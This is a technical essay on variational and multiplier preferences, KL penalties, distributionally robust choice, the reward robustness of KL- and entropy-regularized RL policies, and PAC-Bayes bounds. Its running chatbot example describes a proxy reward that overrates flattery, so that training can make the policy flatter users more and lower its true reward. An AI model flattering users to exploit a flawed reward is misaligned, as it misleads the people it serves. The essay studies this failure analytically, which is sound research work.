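Some of the axioms for variational preferences are mild. The decision maker can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, she ranks it at least as high. She isn't indifferent among all acts, and her preferences satisfy two continuity conditions that no finite set of choices could refute. The most doubtful of these axioms is that she can rank any two acts, since someone with two incompatible models of a machine may have no settled view on a bet that only one of them favors.

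Uncertainty aversion requires that a decision maker who is indifferent between two acts like a mixture of them at least as much as either. The mixture can hedge, because a state that is bad for one act may be good for the other. This requirement describes a cautious temperament, and someone who enjoys long shots with unknown odds violates it without making any obvious mistake.

Weak certainty independence requires that if a decision maker prefers one act to another when each is mixed with a sure prize, she still prefers it when a different sure prize is used in the same proportion. In effect, adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of both acts never changes her choice. One can object that a comfortable person has less reason to fear a wrong model than someone close to ruin, even when the possible gains and losses in utility are the same.

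Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, called certainty independence, also lets the proportion vary. Multiplier preferences violate it. A 50 percent chance of a ticket with a stake of 2, and otherwise nothing, is equivalent in expected utility to a ticket with a stake of 1, so diluting both options this way reverses the choice between the ticket and the sure payment. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) explains the axiom for a statistician choosing between two estimators. Suppose that, whichever she chooses, a random device may switch her to a third procedure with a fixed expected error. Under certainty independence, neither the probability of the switch nor the fixed error should affect her choice.

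The remaining axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts pay the same on some event, the amount they pay there must not affect the choice between them. Suppose the casino first tosses a coin, which the gambler also distrusts, with a reference probability of one half for heads. On heads she gets either the gamble or 0.75, whichever she chose beforehand. On tails she gets the same amount in either case. With a radius of 0.1, that amount matters:

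- If tails pays 0.75, the gamble has a worst case of 0.708, so she chooses the payment.
- If tails pays 10, the gamble has a worst case of 3.45 against 3.34 for the payment, so she chooses the gamble.

In the second case, the adversary uses nearly the whole radius to make tails less likely and has little left for the machine. Under a fixed penalty rate, the two shifts do not compete, and a decision maker with λ = 0.881 chooses the gamble in both cases.

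Andrews and colleagues give an example that makes the principle attractive. A researcher first tests whether a trial assigned treatments as planned. If the trial passes, she will use one of two estimators, and if it fails, she will use some other method. Her choice between the two estimators shouldn't depend on what that other method is. Daniel Ellsberg gave an example against the principle in 1961, using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize for yellow added to each bet, so these people violate the principle. They have a reason, though, because adding yellow makes the odds known for the bet on black and unknown for the bet on red.

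Strzalecki proved that if at least three disjoint events matter to the decision maker, she has multiplier preferences exactly when she satisfies all these axioms, with weak certainty independence replacing the stronger version. Her choices then determine P uniquely, and they determine λ once the scale of utility is fixed. The theorem also covers λ = ∞, which means full trust in P.

The proof derives the KL penalty from axioms that do not involve KL divergence. The sure-thing principle, together with the other axioms, makes the ranking an average across states, E_P[φ(u)], for some increasing function φ. Under weak certainty independence, adding a constant k to every utility must leave the ranking unchanged. This requires φ(x + k) to equal a positive multiple of φ(x) plus a constant, where both numbers may depend on k. The only increasing functions with this property are linear or exponential,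 and uncertainty aversion narrows these to the linear one or −exp(−x/λ). The Donsker–Varadhan formula converts the exponential into a KL penalty. A variational preference that uses any other statistical distance as its penalty has no such average form, so this argument for KL in particular depends on accepting the sure-thing principle.

Andrews and colleagues also axiomatize a combination of the two kinds of preference. Their constrained multiplier preferences exclude some distributions and apply a penalty of λ times the KL divergence to the rest. In their example, two teams run a trial and the researcher trusts only the first. A pure constraint could leave the second team's data unrestricted, treating fabricated results as no less plausible than honest ones. The combined criterion requires the first team's data to follow the model and penalizes the second team's departures from it more heavily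 as they grow.

### The equivalence with risk aversion

The multiplier value is −λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)]. Because −λ log y falls as y rises, ranking acts by this value is the same as ranking them by

E_P[−exp(−r/λ)]

This is ordinary expected utility under the reference distribution, after a concave exponential transformation of the reward. At λ = 0.881, the gamble has a value of −0.389 and the sure 0.75 has a lower value, −0.427. A gambler who is certain that the machine wins with probability 0.9 but is this risk-averse makes the same choice as one who fears that the machine is worse. The two also agree on every other bet that pays a definite prize in each state. Strzalecki concludes that such purely subjective bets cannot distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility.

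Control theorists had known the exponential criterion since the 1970s as risk-sensitive control. Hansen and colleagues show that, in continuous time, this criterion has the same value function as the game against an adversary who is penalized for divergence. They also give a third interpretation, in which the agent has ordinary preferences but believes the tilted distribution. For the gamble, such an agent believes the machine wins with probability 0.743.

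The third interpretation holds only for the act that the belief was derived from. A ticket that pays 1 on a loss is worth 0.257 to a person who believes the probability of a win is 0.743, but about 0.001 to the constraint decision maker, because the worst distribution for that ticket makes a loss unlikely. The interpretation is still useful because, as QuantEcon explains, the robust decision is optimal under some belief and therefore undominated in the sense of Bayesian decision theory.

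Constraint preferences have no such equivalent in risk aversion. An expected-utility maximizer with smooth utility and no other risks will accept any favorable bet if the stake is small enough. At a price of 0.85 per unit, she would buy some quantity of tickets on the machine, while the constraint decision maker would buy none. Bets on the machine alone can therefore distinguish a fixed radius from risk aversion.

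The equivalence also holds in statistics. According to Andrews and colleagues, a researcher with multiplier preferences ranks estimators as if the model were correct and her loss were exp(L/λ) instead of L. They find that the maximum likelihood estimator is still the best choice in large samples under squared-error loss, provided there are no further restrictions on how the model may fail. Her fear that the model is wrong makes her expect larger errors but doesn't change which estimator she uses.

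### Ellsberg's two urns

A comparison with known odds can separate the two attitudes. In Ellsberg's other example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people don't care which color they bet on in either urn, but they strictly prefer to bet on the first urn. Expected utility cannot explain this preference, because indifference between the colors in the unknown urn means that each has a subjective probability of one half, which makes the two urns equivalent bets.

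Let a winning bet have utility 1. A decision maker with multiplier preferences values the known urn at 0.5, because in Strzalecki's framework the adversary can change the probabilities of the uncertain states but not the known odds. At λ = 0.881 she values the unknown urn at 0.365. Under constraint preferences with a radius of 0.1, she would value it at 0.28. A gambler who applies the exponential transformation to every prize, whether or not she knows the odds, values both urns at 0.365. Valuing the urns differently is therefore evidence of something beyond ordinary risk aversion.

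Strzalecki shows how to use this to measure λ. An experimenter first asks a person what sure payment she considers as good as a bet on the known urn. Her answer reveals how curved her utility for money is, and her answer to the same question about the unknown urn then gives λ.

Even so, her choices between the urns don't establish that she fears a wrong model. Multiplier preferences also describe a person who is confident that each color has probability one half but dislikes variation from unknown odds more than variation from known ones. This attitude, which Strzalecki calls second-order risk aversion, predicts the same choices.

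The result also depends on which probabilities the adversary may change. In the urn with three colors, multiplier preferences can reproduce the common choices if the uncertain state is the number of black balls and the draw is a lottery with known odds given that number. Bets on red and on "black or yellow" then have the same odds in every state, so the adversary cannot make them worse. If the state is instead the color of the ball, bets on colors are purely subjective, and multiplier preferences cannot reproduce those choices.

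### Doubting each model and doubting the weights

Many decision makers have several models and no firm view of which is best. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent call doubt about how to weight the models ambiguity, and doubt about the models themselves misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether a person accepts that further evidence would, in the long run, show her set of models to be adequate. She accepts this under ambiguity but not under misspecification.

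*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a criterion for a decision maker who doubts both which of her models is right and whether any of them is. She starts from a set of models with some theoretical or empirical support, and the adversary is penalized by λ times the divergence of its chosen distribution from the nearest model in the set. Suppose one model of the machine gives a winning probability of 0.85 and another gives 0.95. If she fears only picking the wrong model, she values the gamble at 0.85. If she also distrusts both models, with λ = 0.881, she values it at 0.758.

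Their penalty is zero only for the models in the set. A KL ball of positive radius imposes no penalty on a whole region around the reference, so in their terms it expresses ambiguity over a larger set of models. They therefore reject full certainty independence as an axiom for a person who fears misspecification, because it would make her neutral toward misspecification. In an earlier draft of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) prove that, under a KL penalty, she is still willing despite this fear to bet on one event over another for the same prizes if every model in the set makes the first at least as likely as the second.

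Hashidate studies a related criterion that uses weights instead of the worst model. Let w(M) be the weight on model M, λ₁ the price of departing from any given model and λ₂ the price of departing from the weights. The decision maker first values the act under each model and then combines the values:

V_M = −λ₁ log E_M[exp(−r/λ₁)]

V = −λ₂ log Σ w(M) exp(−V_M/λ₂)

If both penalty coefficients equal λ, then exp(−V_M/λ) is E_M[exp(−r/λ)]. The sum becomes a single expectation under the weighted average of the models, and the criterion reduces to ordinary multiplier preferences with that average as the reference distribution. Hansen and Sargent noticed this special case in 2007. Hashidate proves that, unless all the weight is on one model, equal coefficients are also necessary for the two penalties to amount to a single KL penalty on the joint distribution of models and states.

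When the two penalty parameters, λ₁ and λ₂, differ, the decision maker's apparent caution varies from act to act. In Hashidate's example, an investor gives equal weight to two forecasts. Both put the probability of a normal year at 0.3, but one gives a boom 0.5 and a crash 0.2, and the other reverses these. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 3, she values a claim that pays in a normal year as if she had a single λ of 1. For a claim that pays in a boom, it would have to be 1.06, because about a tenth of that claim's variance comes from disagreement between the forecasts. No single λ and reference distribution fit both choices. An observer who knew her forecasts could use such differences to estimate λ₁ and λ₂ separately.

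Equal penalties also remove Ellsberg's preference for the known urn when the adversary may distort the draw from either urn. Suppose the unknown urn has either 20 or 80 red balls, with equal weight on each. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.881, a bet on red is worth 0.365 from either urn, because the average probability of red is one half in both. If she fully trusts each composition and doubts only the weights, with λ₂ unchanged, the bet is worth 0.5 from the known urn and 0.45 from the unknown one. In general, she prefers the known urn only if λ₂ is below λ₁, and the unknown one if λ₂ is above λ₁.

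Data also affect the two penalties differently. If one of the models is correct, observations gradually move all the weight to it, and λ₂ stops mattering. Hashidate proves that a decision maker who trusts each model completely ends up with ordinary expected utility. Otherwise λ₁ still matters, because a favored model can be wrong. Hansen and colleagues keep this concern relevant over an infinite horizon by allowing alternatives that can be hard to detect in any finite record, even though an infinite record would reveal them. In the casino example, λ₂ applies to the uncertainty left after seeing only ten plays, and λ₁ to the possibility that someone has changed the machine.

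### Robustness as a reason and as a description

One response to the equivalence is that robustness explains nothing. If preferences only summarize choices, then a fear that the model is wrong is just risk aversion under a more respectable name when both lead to the same bets on the machine. Calling it robustness can also hide how extreme a choice is. At a stake of 10, the multiplier decision maker pays at most 2.03 for a ticket with an expected payoff of 9. The label makes this choice more reasonable only if she has reason to consider a machine that almost always loses.

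The opposite response is that a reason can be good even if choices don't reveal it. Suppose the casino opens the machine and proves that it wins with probability 0.9. A gambler who feared a wrong model should now act on the expected payoff, while one who disliked risk has no reason to change. The two made the same bets before the inspection but disagree about what would justify betting differently. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take this view. Their aim is normative, so they take the set of models as given rather than inferring it from choices. They also distinguish what a person genuinely judges better, which may leave some acts unranked, from the complete ranking she needs to act. Hansen and Sargent would replace "rational" with "prudent", and endorse Savage's remark that axioms can be forgotten once they have justified a criterion.

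By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the multiplier value V(λ) also guarantees an expected reward of at least V(λ) − λ KL(Q‖P) under any distribution Q. If the machine wins with probability 0.8, the bound at λ = 0.881 is 0.792, just below the true expectation. The guarantee doesn't depend on why a gambler uses the multiplier value, so it also holds for one who is risk-averse and has never considered that her model might be wrong.

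The second response is better, but it means that cautious behavior can't count as evidence that an agent is guarding against a wrong model. The axioms also don't determine how large λ should be. Anyone who justifies a particular λ by robustness has to judge how far the world could plausibly be from P, whereas a risk-averse gambler can appeal to her tastes alone.

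## What a KL-penalized policy is robust to

The adversary in distributionally robust optimization multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−r/λ), while an agent under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each action by exp(r/β). The exponents have opposite signs, so the two values lie on opposite sides of the ordinary mean:

−λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)] ≤ E_P[r]

β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] ≥ E_π0[r]

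A decision is robust to the adversary's tilt if it still looks good afterward. The agent's tilt favors actions with high proxy reward, including those whose proxy reward is too high. So the policy isn't robust just because the two tilts share the same algebra. A separate argument shows that the policy is robust, but only to certain errors in the reward function.

### Tilting outcomes the agent does not control

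Ortega and colleagues write both values as one formula, with an inverse temperature that can be positive or negative. As the inverse temperature goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, the value rises from the lowest possible reward through the mean to the highest. They interpret the sign as describing who determines the outcome. It is positive when the agent or a friend acting for it chooses, zero when the outcome is pure chance, and negative when an opponent chooses or the agent distrusts its model. Each branching point in a decision tree can have its own inverse temperature, so an agent can plan optimistically about its own later choices and cautiously about its environment.

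Applying the positive sign to chance is a mistake. Suppose the gambler uses the agent's formula for the casino's machine, with β = 0.881. The tilt raises the winning probability from 0.9 to 0.966, and after the KL penalty she values the ticket at 0.938, although its average payoff is 0.9. This tilt is reckless for a buyer but prudent for a seller, who loses when the ticket wins. A cautious seller with λ = 0.881 would accept no less than 0.938 for it.

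The mistake is worse for long shots. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.001 has an average payoff of 0.01, but the formula gives it a value of 3.92. That value is correct for an agent that controls the outcome. If π0 spreads its probability evenly over a thousand actions and one of them has a payoff of 10, the agent can choose that action 98.8 percent of the time. Its average payoff is then 9.88 and its KL penalty is 5.96, which leaves 3.92.

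Caplin and Leahy's 2019 theory of wishful thinking models the gambler's mistake: a person adopts beliefs that make her prospects look better, subject to a relative-entropy penalty for distorting them. Hashidate identifies the optimistic value with the value in this theory. A KL-penalized policy avoids wishful thinking only if the KL penalty applies to the agent's own choices and the probabilities of everything else stay fixed. An agent that tilted whole sequences of actions and events toward high reward would plan as if favorable events were more likely than they are.

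### A lower bound on the true reward

The robustness argument concerns the proxy error. Write e(a) for the amount by which the proxy overstates the reward of action a, so that the true reward is r(a) − e(a). The Donsker–Varadhan formula, with e/β as the function and π0 as the reference, gives for any policy π

E_π[e/β] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(e/β)]

Multiplying by β and subtracting both sides from the expected proxy reward gives

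E_π[r − e] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp(e/β)]

The left side is the expected true reward. The first two terms on the right are the agent's objective, and the last term doesn't depend on π. An agent that maximizes the penalized proxy reward therefore maximizes this lower bound on the true reward, without knowing anything about the error.

The last term measures how badly the proxy overestimates the actions that π0 takes, with exponentially more weight on larger overestimates. In the chatbot example, the proxy overrates flattery by 1.5 and rates the plain reply correctly. At β = 1 the agent's objective is 0.295 and the error term is 0.528, so the bound is −0.233, just below the policy's expected true reward of −0.202. At β = 0.25 the bound is −0.485 and the expected true reward is −0.466. The bound is quite accurate here, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy does as well as the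 reference policy, which would have earned −0.1.

An error can lower this bound even if it averages to zero. If the error is Gaussian under π0, with mean m and standard deviation σ, the last term equals m + σ²/(2β). An unbiased proxy (m = 0) with σ = 1 therefore lowers the guarantee by 0.5 at β = 1 and by 2 at β = 0.25. The inequality holds for errors from any source, such as a small sample, careless raters or a changed world. PAC-Bayes bounds start from the same inequality and use random sampling to limit the last term.

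### The errors that the penalty covers

When E_π0[exp(e/β)] is at most 1, the error term is zero or negative, and the expected true reward is at least as high as the agent's objective. Brekelmans and colleagues derive this condition as the limit on an imaginary adversary who alters the reward. They also show that the guarantee is exact. For a given policy π, the worst error within the limit is

e*(a) = β log(π(a)/π0(a))

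It satisfies the limit with equality, because exp(e*/β) is π/π0, whose average under π0 is 1. Its average under π is β KL(π‖π0), which is the whole penalty. So

min over e with E_π0[exp(e/β)] ≤ 1 of E_π[r − e] = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0)

KL-penalized choice thus picks the policy with the best worst case over this set of errors. The worst error overrates the actions that π takes more often than π0 and underrates those it takes less often.

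Every error in the set has an average of at most zero under π0, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. This means the proxy cannot overestimate on average for the actions that the reference policy takes. If the average error is exactly zero, the proxy must be right about every action that π0 takes.

For a single action, π0(a) exp(e(a)/β) can't exceed 1, which means

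e(a) ≤ β log(1/π0(a))

At β = 1, the set allows the proxy to overrate an action that the reference policy π0 takes half the time by at most 0.69, and one that it takes once in a million times by at most 13.8. Overestimates of size t or more can have a total probability of at most exp(−t/β) under π0, so at β = 1 the proxy can overrate at most 5 percent of π0's actions by 3 or more. The set allows underestimates of any size.

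A larger β enlarges the set. As β approaches zero, the set shrinks to the errors that overrate no action, and as β grows, it expands toward all errors whose average under π0 is zero or negative. Brekelmans and colleagues plot this for two actions. Under a strong penalty, the boundary of the set is nearly a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two reference probabilities. Under a weak penalty, the boundary approaches a right angle.

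The chatbot's proxy is outside the set at β = 1, because the exponential average of its error is 1.70, which is above the limit of 1. But the penalized policy is still the most robust choice if the limit is any other positive number C, because changing the limit from 1 to C lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount, β log C. The choice of C only affects how much reward the policy can guarantee. With C = 1.70, the chatbot's guarantee is −0.233, as before.

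### A worked example and the indifference property

The table compares four policies in an example with two actions, whose proxy rewards are 1 and 0. The reference policy picks each action with probability 1/2, and β = 1.

| Probability of the first action | Expected proxy reward | KL penalty | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
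| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The KL-penalized policy takes the first action with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269. The worst error for this policy makes the proxy reward 0.380 too high for the first action and 0.620 too low for the second, so both actions have a true reward of 0.620.

The two rewards are equal because the optimal policy is the tilt π0(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z. Its worst error is therefore r(a) − β log Z, and subtracting this from r(a) leaves β log Z for every action. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved this indifference and connected it to game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, a player who randomizes must be indifferent among the actions she uses.

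Their adversary can choose any error but must pay an exponential price for it. In the notation used here, the price can be written

β (E_π0[exp(e/β)] − 1)

Ortega and Lee leave out the factor β and the −1, which adds a constant to every optimal cost but doesn't affect the policy. The adversary's penalty is zero at the worst error, so an adversary who faces the penalty and one who obeys the limit choose the same error. It also doesn't matter who moves first. If the agent commits to 0.731, no error within the limit can push its expected true reward below 0.620. If the adversary commits to its error first, every policy has an expected true reward of 0.620.

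Randomizing protects the agent. A policy that always takes the first action lets the adversary use its whole allowance on that action and overrate it by log 2, or about 0.693. Spreading probability over both actions forces the adversary to divide its allowance. Without a KL penalty, the adversary in Ortega and Lee's framework can't alter the reward, and a deterministic policy is optimal.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove more generally, in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, that the optimal policy for any concave objective also maximizes ordinary expected reward under some worst-case reward function. They find this striking because the penalty departs from expected utility and the theorem seems to restore it. For a KL penalty, however, the indifference property makes the result much less informative. In the example, the worst-case reward is 0.620 for both actions, so always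 taking the second action also maximizes expected reward. The policy with probability 0.731 is distinguished only by doing better than the others when the adversary can respond to the chosen policy.

### Several steps and the grid world

In a sequential problem, the agent moves through states and the penalty applies to its choice in each one. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the limit on the adversary then applies to each state separately. The worst error for an action is the action's advantage, meaning its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, minus the value of the current state. Husain and colleagues derive the corresponding worst-case reward:

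V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the optimal penalized value from state s, s′ is the next state and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. If the agent collects this reward at every step, the term −γV(s′) from one step cancels the V(s′) from the next, so every policy gets the same total, the value of the starting state. The indifference property therefore holds for whole plans as well as single choices.

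Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world. The agent receives 5 for picking up a pill, loses 1 for stepping into water and gets nothing otherwise. They trained it at three strengths of entropy regularization, which rewards the agent for acting randomly and leads to the same policy as a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. Then they computed the worst-case change in reward for each move. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down toward the water. Under weak regularization, the policy is almost deterministic and withstands only small reductions in reward. Stronger regularization lets it withstand larger reductions but lowers the value it guarantees.

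The two-action example has the same tradeoff:

| β | Probability of the first action | Limit on overrating either action | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.17 | 0.831 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.69 | 0.620 |
| 4 | 0.562 | 2.77 | 0.531 |

The guarantee approaches 0.5, the reference policy's expected proxy reward, as β grows. Raising β protects against a larger set of errors but lowers the guaranteed reward.

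The grid-world results confirm the calculations, including the trained agent's indifference among moves. They are not independent evidence of robustness, because the worst-case formula produced the altered rewards. An independent test would need reward errors from another source, such as a trained reward model.

### One policy and two robust sets

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied the entropy version directly. Their objective adds β times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. With n actions, the KL divergence from the uniform policy is log n minus the entropy, so the entropy objective exceeds the KL objective by β log n for every policy. The optimal policy is the same, but the robust set isn't. For entropy, the limit on the adversary becomes

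Σ exp(e(a)/β) ≤ 1

summed over the actions without reference probabilities. This is the earlier condition with C = 1/n.

In the two-action example, the policy still takes the first action with probability 0.731, but the worst-case true reward is now 1.313 for both actions, which is higher than either proxy reward. Brekelmans and colleagues conclude that, on this account, an entropy-regularized policy is robust only to increases in reward. The set doesn't contain the case where the proxy is correct, because zero error for both actions gives a sum of 2. The set also moves further from the proxy as β grows, so Eysenbach and Levine argue in an appendix that stronger regularization could make a policy less robust. With the uniform reference policy restored, C is 1 and a larger β enlarges the set.

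Eysenbach and Levine describe the limit on the logarithm of the sum as a positive constant ε. Exact equality with the entropy objective requires ε to be zero, because a positive ε lowers the worst case by ε. This difference doesn't affect which policy is chosen, for the same reason that C doesn't.

They also tested robustness to changed rewards on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with entropy regularization did well under the worst-case reward, while policies from standard training did not. But that worst-case reward is r − log π, whose expected total is exactly the entropy objective. The experiment therefore scored all the policies on the objective that only the entropy-regularized ones were trained to maximize.

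So you can't tell from a policy alone which errors it is robust to. The designer also has to choose C, and 1 is the smallest value that allows the proxy to be right. This is a good reason to prefer the KL version of the guarantee, but it depends on what the designer wants the set to contain, not on how the policy behaves.

### Changes in how the world responds

In a one-step problem, replacing the casino's machine is just an error in the expected reward of playing it. Over several steps, a change in the environment also alters which states the agent reaches. Eysenbach and Levine prove a result for such changes in dynamics, but it is much weaker than the one for rewards. It requires positive rewards, and the agent must train on a different reward from the one it wants to protect:

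(1/T) log r + the entropy of the next state

Here T is the number of steps. The logarithm makes the agent averse to low rewards, and the entropy term favors places where the environment is already unpredictable. The guarantee is T times the exponential of the entropy-regularized value on this pessimistic reward. This is a lower bound on performance under changed dynamics, so the policy that maximizes it need not be the most robust one. Eysenbach and Levine state that the agent isn't robust to changed dynamics for the reward on which it trains.

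The set of dynamics is also unusual because, taken literally, it usually excludes the dynamics on which the agent trained. A lemma shows that the set's size is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy tolerates more change. The lemma's exact formula for the size is T times the sum of the average entropies of the policy and the next state. But the measure of change isn't zero when the dynamics stay the same. With finitely many states and actions, it equals T times the logarithm of the number of action–state pairs, which is larger than the set's size unless the policy and the next state are both uniformly distributed. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the set differs from the KL balls of earlier work and that the policy may not be robust over those.

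The physical simulations are better evidence than the theorem, because the disturbances didn't come from the theorem's formula. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Both standard and entropy-regularized policies succeeded almost every time for small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters only the entropy-regularized policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. In a pushing task where the puck was moved partway through, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient could handle large displacements. On benchmark tasks with altered masses, a large coefficient did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

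Their explanation is that the regularized policy had learned many routes to the goal, and some of them stayed open when an obstacle blocked the others. A KL penalty preserves this variety only if the reference policy has it. An agent held close to a reference policy that always takes one route will mostly take that route too, and an obstacle on it will stop both policies.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show what exact protection against changed dynamics requires. They allow the transition probabilities in each state to vary within a ball of radius α_P, and find that the robust value subtracts

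α_P γ ‖v‖ ‖π_s‖

where v lists the values of all states, π_s is the policy in state s, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. This penalty grows with the value of the future, because a wrong turn costs more when more is at stake. A penalty on the policy alone has no such term. Derman and colleagues therefore conclude that policy regularization accounts for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain dynamics. They also object that Eysenbach and Levine treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately, which leaves open how the policy performs when both change together.

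### Choosing the errors before the penalty

Derman and colleagues work in the opposite direction from the other papers, starting with the errors that a designer considers possible and deriving the penalty from them. If the rewards in a state can be wrong by any vector of length at most α, the penalty is α‖π_s‖. Their method makes robust planning fast. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a conventional robust algorithm that solved a minimization at every step. Both gave the same values.

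The robust policy depends on which errors are considered possible. In the earlier example, the two actions have proxy rewards of 1 and 0. If we know only that the squares of the two errors sum to at most 1 (a ball of radius 1), the robust policy always takes the first action. If the radius is 2, so that the squares sum to at most 4, it takes the first action with probability 0.689. The KL-penalized policy randomizes at every β, which is right for the exponential set of errors but unnecessary for the ball of radius 1.

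Derman and colleagues can also recover the KL penalty, but only by letting the set depend on the policy. The error for each action may then be anything up to β log(π(a)/π0(a)). For the policy with probability 0.731, the proxy must underrate the second action by at least 0.620, which excludes a correct proxy, although the set for the uniform policy includes one. The true reward doesn't change with the policy that a designer is considering, so it is hard to interpret this set as a description of her uncertainty. The set that Brekelmans and colleagues derive contains this one and, in a one-step problem, is the same for every policy.

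Even that set comes from the penalty, not from evidence about the proxy. Husain and colleagues' theorem covers every concave objective, including those for imitating an expert and exploring without a reward. Ortega and Lee derive adversaries for power-function penalties and for the variance penalty in portfolio theory. Since nearly any reasonable penalty is robust to something, the existence of an adversary is not a reason to choose KL in particular. The reason would have to be that real proxy errors resemble those in the exponential set.

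A designer who knows that some rewards are more reliable than others has reason to doubt this. Suppose the gambler can play the machine, with an expected payoff of 0.9, or take a sure 0.75. If π0 chooses each half the time, the KL-penalized policy at β = 0.881 plays with probability 0.54. It favors playing at every β, because playing has the higher proxy reward. But a decision maker who guards against the worst case in a KL ball of radius 0.1 around the machine's odds takes the sure 0.75.

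The difference arises because the set of errors depends only on π0 and β. It allows the same error for the sure payment as for the machine, although only the machine's payoff is uncertain. If the machine now wins half the time, the error is 0.4 for playing and zero for the payment. The exponential average is then 1.29, which exceeds C = 1, so this error is outside the set. To be cautious about the machine specifically, the designer would have to lower the machine's proxy reward before applying the penalty, or use a reference policy that rarely plays. The two-coefficient formula that Hahami and colleagues propose lowers the proxy reward.

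One reply is that π0 can carry this information. If people built π0 from actions with a good record, a low probability under π0 is a sign that nobody has checked the action thoroughly. The set then sensibly allows larger errors where less is known. This reply depends on how π0 was built, and it fails for actions that are rare under π0 but well understood, or common but badly misjudged.

### A guaranteed level is not a guaranteed improvement

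Brekelmans and colleagues define robustness relative to the value of the penalized objective. The true reward will be at least that high for any error in the set. Developers usually want to know instead whether the new policy is better than the one they started with.

In the chatbot example, the guarantee can hold even when training makes the policy worse. Suppose that β = 1 and that the proxy overrates flattery by 1.5 and underrates the plain reply by 2.04, an error just within the set. The penalized policy flatters with probability 0.40 and earns a true reward of 1.01, well above its guarantee of 0.295. The reference policy flatters half as often and earns 1.53, so training has lowered the true reward by 0.52.

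No policy except the reference policy π0 is certain to do at least as well as π0 over the same set. Any other policy must take some action less often than π0 does, and the set allows the proxy to underrate that action by any amount.

A guarantee of improvement needs a limit on how much the error varies. Write ē for the average error under π0. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to e − ē gives

true improvement ≥ proxy improvement − β KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp((e − ē)/β)]

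where both improvements are relative to π0. A constant error now cancels, as it should, since it can't mislead the agent about which action is better. In the original chatbot example, with flattery overrated by 1.5 and the plain reply rated correctly, the proxy improvement net of the penalty is 0.095 and the error term is 0.228. The bound is −0.133, and the actual change is −0.102.

If the proxy reward and its error are both Gaussian under π0, with variances σ_r² and σ_e², the best guaranteed improvement at a given β is

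(σ_r² − σ_e²) / (2β)

When the proxy varies more than its error, the guaranteed gain over π0 is positive and keeps growing as β falls, so it is largest under the weakest possible penalty. When the error varies more, the agent should stay at π0. Gaussian errors therefore never make an intermediate β best. A designer who wants to justify an intermediate β by robustness needs evidence that large errors become more common, relative to large proxy rewards, than they would be under a Gaussian.

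## The generalization-bound rationale compared

Random sampling is one source of proxy error that a theorem can bound. If an agent estimates each reward by averaging independent records, large overestimates are rare, and their probability depends on the number of records and the range of the rewards. PAC-Bayes bounds turn this limit on overestimates into a guarantee that contains a KL penalty. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability over the random data and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior distributions of Bayesian statistics, although the bounds don't require Bayes's rule.

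### Deriving the bound

Let h be a hypothesis, such as a rule for deciding whether an email is spam. The learner has n cases, drawn independently from one distribution, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. L(h) is the expected loss of h on a new case from that distribution, and L̂(h) is its average loss on the n cases. Before seeing the cases, the learner fixes a prior P over hypotheses. Afterward she chooses a posterior Q, which can be any distribution over hypotheses, and draws the hypothesis she uses from it. She can compute her observed loss, E_Q[L̂], and wants an upper bound on her true loss, E_Q[L].

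The proof below rearranges one that Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, adapts from Olivier Catoni. It starts by applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the gap between true and observed loss, multiplied by a positive number η:

η E_Q[L − L̂] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(η(L − L̂))]

This holds for every Q and every dataset, so the learner may choose Q after looking at the data. The only term left to bound is the last one, which doesn't involve Q.

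Next, hold one hypothesis fixed and average over all the samples the learner might have drawn. Hoeffding's lemma states that if a random quantity X lies in an interval of length 1, the average of exp(t(E[X] − X)) is at most exp(t²/8). The gap L(h) − L̂(h) is an average of n independent terms of this kind, so its exponential moment is a product of n factors with t = η/n. Writing E_S for the average over samples, we get

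E_S[exp(η(L(h) − L̂(h)))] ≤ exp(η²/(8n))

The same limit applies to every hypothesis, so it also applies to their average under P. Since the learner fixed P before drawing the sample, we can exchange the two averages:

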